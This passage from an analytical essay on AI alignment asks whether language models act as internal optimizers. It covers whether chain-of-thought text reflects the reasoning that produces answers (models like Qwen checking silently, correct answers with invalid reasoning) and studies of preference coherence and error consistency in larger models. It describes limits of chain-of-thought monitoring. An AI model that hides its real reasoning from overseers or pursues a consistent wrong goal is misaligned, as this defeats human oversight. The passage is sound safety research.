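It seems reasonable to treat the model and its chain of thought as one system, even though the text is outside the network. The network writes the text and reads it back, and no other program directs the search. Similarly, a person who does a calculation on paper is still doing the calculation themselves. The combined system would count as an internal optimizer whenever it actually compares candidates by an objective.

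Where the search takes place still matters for oversight, because developers can read a chain of thought but need probes and interventions to find a plan inside a forward pass. But reading the chain of thought is useful only if the written reasoning determines the answer.

The Countdown results give some reason for doubt. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it wrote one combination after another, without commenting on any of them, until it found the right one. It still had to recognise the right combination, so the checking had presumably moved out of the text and into the forward pass.

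A chain of thought can also be wrong when the answer is right. Yue and colleagues examined the trained model's correct answers to 25 hard grade-school problems and found no valid reasoning for two of them. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that R1's vivid first-person style mainly reflects how DeepSeek designed its training, and may lead users to trust it too much. DeepSeek also found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly reduced its performance, so a company that cared only about performance would have some reason to let the reasoning become harder to read.

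Researchers can test the connection between the written steps and the answer by changing an intermediate result, as they could with the values in the chess model's written trees. But if the answer stays the same, the model may have computed it elsewhere or corrected the error.

### Whether larger models pursue one objective

The most worrying kind of internal optimizer would pursue the same objective across many situations. If models become more like this as they get larger, their preferences should become more consistent. Their mistakes should too, because an optimizer with the wrong objective would keep erring in the same direction.

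*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether language models' choices between outcomes fit a utility function, which assigns each outcome a value on a single scale. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If A has a value of 10 and B has a value of 0, a coin toss between them should have a value of 5. The paper reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and concludes that value systems emerge in language models.

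This evidence concerns only models' answers, and it has a less worrying explanation. Larger models are better at imitating people, including at keeping a character's opinions consistent from one question to the next. A model could also answer every question from a memorised ranking without searching for anything. And consistent answers to hypothetical questions do not show that a model would act on the same preferences during a long task.

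Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have a total error of 9, but only the first always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

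The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, errors were still much less consistent in the longer ones, even though accuracy was similar.

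Longer reasoning may be more a symptom of inconsistent errors than a cause of them. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. They think the larger budget probably allows more backtracking and correction. But an unusually long attempt at a given budget may be one in which the reasoning has gone wrong.

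Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The larger models were not necessarily more erratic overall, because consistency here depends on variance's share of the error, which can rise even when variance falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, variance's share rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

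Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimizer. A program moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and the transformers learned to predict each step from the current position. The transformers then continued from their own predictions. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers suggest that the transformers learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

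This result is almost the opposite of Krueger's concern that an imitator would become a capable planner with the wrong goal. But the transformers were trained only on positions that the program had reached, so they had no practice recovering from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, so the result may have more to do with imitation than with size.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail unpredictably, as in an industrial accident, than to consistently pursue the wrong goal. They argue partly that systems which optimize a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so AI is unlikely to become an optimizer without considerable effort. This argument is weak because systems that play chess well are also extremely rare among all possible systems, and training produces them anyway. Their experiments are better evidence,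 but they used tasks with clear correct answers and rewards that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is wrong, consistent errors could dominate as models improve.

Neither kind of consistency shows whether a model searches. A program that searches a few random possibilities and stops early may make a different mistake each time, while a lookup table with a wrong entry repeats the same mistake without searching. The goal-directed behaviour of AI agents deployed in 2026 also doesn't reveal their internal structure, because search and a large enough set of heuristics can produce the same actions.
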